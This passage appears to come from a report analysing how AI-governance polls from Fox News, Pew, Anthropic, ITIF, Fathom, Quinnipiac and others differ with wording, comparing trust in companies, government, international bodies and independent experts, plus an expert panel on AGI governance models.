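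A Fox News poll in May 2026 used a similar format, asking voters to rate each body separately. Of those polled, 54% said tech companies had a great deal of responsibility, 51% said the federal government did, and 39% said state governments did. "Responsibility" may not mean power, since a voter can hold a company responsible for harm its product causes and still want someone else to write the rules.

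The two Fox formats may also help explain why surveys differ on men's and women's trust in industry. In RAND's survey, men were more likely than women to choose private firms over "none of the above". In the December Fox poll, women, not men, preferred to let the industry monitor itself. Both could be true if many women would reject all the holders on offer but pick the industry when "none" isn't available. Women and younger voters in that poll also wanted slower development, so wanting caution did not lead them to choose the government.

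### Trust in companies, from 14% to 61%

The share of Americans who trust the companies depends heavily on what pollsters call those companies. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 61% trusted "tech companies" in the spring of 2026, compared with 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. Fathom sponsored the original California bill for private AI regulators, so it has an interest in showing that people want someone other than politicians in charge.

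Anthropic (2026) published a much larger survey in June, for which YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. AI companies came last, with only 15% of respondents trusting them to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The figure was 19% for state and local government and 20% each for the federal government and international bodies.

The result is unflattering to Anthropic, which paid for the survey, and that makes it more believable. But Anthropic has an interest in the other results, because its policy proposals call for the outside testing and government powers that the public seems to want. The sample was large enough to give a national margin of error of 0.6 points, but that doesn't correct for any bias from how the questions were worded.

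Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 24% of respondents had a lot of trust or some trust in "the leaders of AI companies." In February, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, had asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, and 14% named AI companies (*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026).

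| Survey | What people judged | Share trusting it |
|---|---|---|
| Fathom, spring 2026 | Tech companies | 61% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | 24% |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | AI companies, to make decisions about AI | 15% |
| ITIF, February 2026 | AI companies, as the most trusted of several bodies | 14% |

Opinion can't have shifted this far and back in less than a year. "Tech companies" may remind people of phones and online maps, while "leaders of AI companies" may bring to mind a few billionaires. The questions also differ in how much trust they require. A person can trust a company somewhat and still not want it to decide how AI develops.

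Companies lose by a narrower margin when they are compared with government. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that 52% of voters thought big tech was the greater threat to the country's future, while 47% chose big government. In 2019, 58% chose big government and 35% chose big tech. Since voters had to choose one, the change could come from more fear of companies, less fear of government, or both.

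### The party in power

Surveys that ask about "the government" partly measure what people think of the president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares the shares of Americans who had little or no confidence when asked the same questions in two different years.

| | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively, 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
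| Government to regulate AI effectively, 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to use AI responsibly, 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to use AI responsibly, 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Trump replaced Biden as president between the two surveys. Republicans went from being 16 points more sceptical of the government than Democrats to 13 points less sceptical, a swing of 29 points, but overall scepticism of the government moved by only five points. The overall figure for companies did not change, because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions by similar amounts.

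An average can therefore stay stable while people switch sides in both directions. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in 2023. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were among the few groups with majority confidence, at 57%. Many of Pew's respondents seem to have given a conditional answer without realizing it.

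Democrats were losing confidence in the government's ability, but they didn't conclude that it should stay out. In the Georgia poll, 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans preferred government regulation to self-regulation. Anthropic found that 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, although only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI. A pollster who asks only whether people want the government involved, or only whether they trust it, will miss those who want it involved but don't trust it. Many Americans may prefer the government because they can vote it out. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* suggests that voting might not help much, since few people think either party handles AI better than the other.

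### What sharing control would cost

Support for international control is wide until people are asked about its trade-offs. Fathom found that 83% of Americans would slow AGI development until people understood the risks better. When it asked about international coordination to manage the slowdown, opinion split almost evenly. Support fell further when Fathom added that the United States would give up some control over its own decisions. In a direct choice, 49% preferred international coordination on AGI and 41% preferred that the US keep full control. Republicans were the only group to favour national control.

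Fox News got a similar result in May, when 51% wanted the US to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49% wanted it to act independently.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by Swartz's firm, Change Research. Most preferred stricter regulation even if America might lose its lead over China as a result. This need not contradict Fathom's findings, because stricter American rules leave the United States in charge of its own AI. Voters may accept falling behind more readily than they accept a foreign vote on what their country does. This would also explain why support for safety rules stays so high despite other drawbacks. In September, Quinnipiac University found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% against.

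The wording also affects how much importance people attach to leading in AI. In RAND's survey, 72% of respondents rated it 6 or higher on a ten-point scale. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center (2026) that it was important for America to be the AI leader. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to focus on competing with China. RAND's figure probably makes Americans sound more competitive than they are, because 6 out of 10 is a low threshold.

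The word "international" also leaves open which countries would take part. Gallup found that Americans preferred developing AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries to developing it alone, but that is very different from wanting to share it with China. A Pew survey of 25 countries asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI. The National (2025) reports that a median of 27% trusted China and 60% did not. The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation* reports that the European Union was trusted most, by roughly half the respondents. Answers about an international body might therefore change considerably if the pollster listed its members.

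The Program for Public Consultation (2025) used a more careful design. It explained some of the concerns about AI before asking for opinions, and it asked about proposals for the federal government and for the international community separately, so respondents could support both. Briefings can push people towards an answer, but 35% of these respondents had heard little or nothing about the concerns before, and an unprepared guess isn't obviously a better measure of what they want.

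### Polls about a single power

Some polls ask about one power at a time. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for ITIF on 25 February 2026, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. ITIF reports that 53% would let AI companies restrict how others use their technology, while 29% would make them give the military full access.

This concerns the power over access, and the public sided with firms. But the question's examples of restrictions were bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are popular in themselves. In the same survey, 79% said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, and 54% thought mass surveillance with AI was too dangerous. Some people may have supported the limits without caring who set them. A question about a company that refused to let the army use its AI to shoot down missiles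 could easily have produced the opposite result.

Only 14% named the companies as the most trusted on AI decisions, so the result also doesn't mean that people trust them. Another 14% named the military, and 25% weren't sure. The result fits the counterweight view better, since that view doesn't depend on trusting firms. The opinions may not have been firm, because 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

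A Verasight survey of 1,690 adults tested support for the main idea in Senator Sanders's bill, which is to require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public wealth fund. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) reports that 69% supported the idea. TechRadar (2026) adds that support was slightly lower, at 64%, when the question mentioned Sanders.

Fathom found that 71% favoured a fund that would share AI-generated wealth with the public without a transfer of stock. That is close to the 69% who backed the proposal with a stock transfer, which suggests that many people liked the money and may not have thought about the votes attached to the shares. The 69% figure therefore does not show that 69% support government control of the companies.

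The Verasight survey gives stronger evidence about public support for stopping AI releases. According to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*, 81% supported letting the government block the release of AI systems it considered too risky. A licensing office would have this power, and it drew more support than the public stake in ownership.

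### A panel of experts

Experts don't agree on a holder either. The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, ran an online panel on the governance of AGI in November and December 2023. Participants could return to the questionnaire as often as they liked, read one another's comments and change their answers. The project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) says 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 answered at least one question.

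They rated five models separately. The figures are the shares who thought a model's effectiveness would be high or very high.

| Model | High or very high |
|---|---|
| Multistakeholder body working with specialised AI systems | 51% |
| UN agency for AGI, with some tasks going to other UN bodies | 47% |
| Decentralised AGI that no one owns | 45% |
| The most powerful chips in a few centres under international supervision | 42% |
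| UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and other AI | 41% |

The order of the models means little. Only ten percentage points separate the top model from the bottom one, or about 23 people if all 229 participants rated both. The participants also weren't a random sample of experts, because the network recruited them through its own branches and contacts.

The shares add up to 226%, so the average panellist who rated all five models would have approved of more than two. Some must have approved of models that are hard to combine. For example, a decentralised AGI that no one owned would have trouble emerging if a few supervised centres held all the best chips.

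The panel was asked about the option that RAND left out, a system with no central holder, and rated it about as highly as a UN agency. But none of the models gave national governments or private firms final authority, because the questionnaire was based on the assumption that AGI needed global governance. The panel also judged how effective each arrangement would be, so a person could rate a UN agency highly and still not want to live under it.

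### What stays the same

Few people want AI companies to be left entirely to themselves. About one in ten voters in the December Fox poll wanted no regulation, and Gallup found that 16% would let each company make its own rules. Whenever a question offers a choice between outside rules and none, a majority chooses outside rules, though the size of that majority varies with the question. In the coding table, the public would therefore give little of the rule-making to firms alone.

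No holder reliably wins a majority when people have to choose from a long list. In the ITIF survey, the most trusted body got only 22%, fewer than the 25% who weren't sure. Large majorities favor "government" when the only alternative is self-regulation, or when the question includes none.

Independent experts come first in almost every survey that offers them as an option. They led with 71% in Fathom's poll and 43% in Anthropic's. An independent scientific or ethics board received 22% in ITIF's, and Gallup's respondents preferred independent experts as testers. The pattern goes back at least to Zhang and Dafoe's survey, where respondents ranked university researchers first for building AI.

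"Independent experts" could mean several kinds of holder. The experts may work for a government inspectorate, an international agency or an auditor that the companies pay, and they may have a veto or only give advice. Anthropic's respondents were less keen on independent bodies with authority. Asked to pick the three things that would best ensure AI benefits humanity, 29% included independent watchdogs with real power, while 47% included making companies legally liable for harm. A better poll would ask who should appoint the experts, who should pay them, and whether they should be able to stop a release that both the company and the government wanted.
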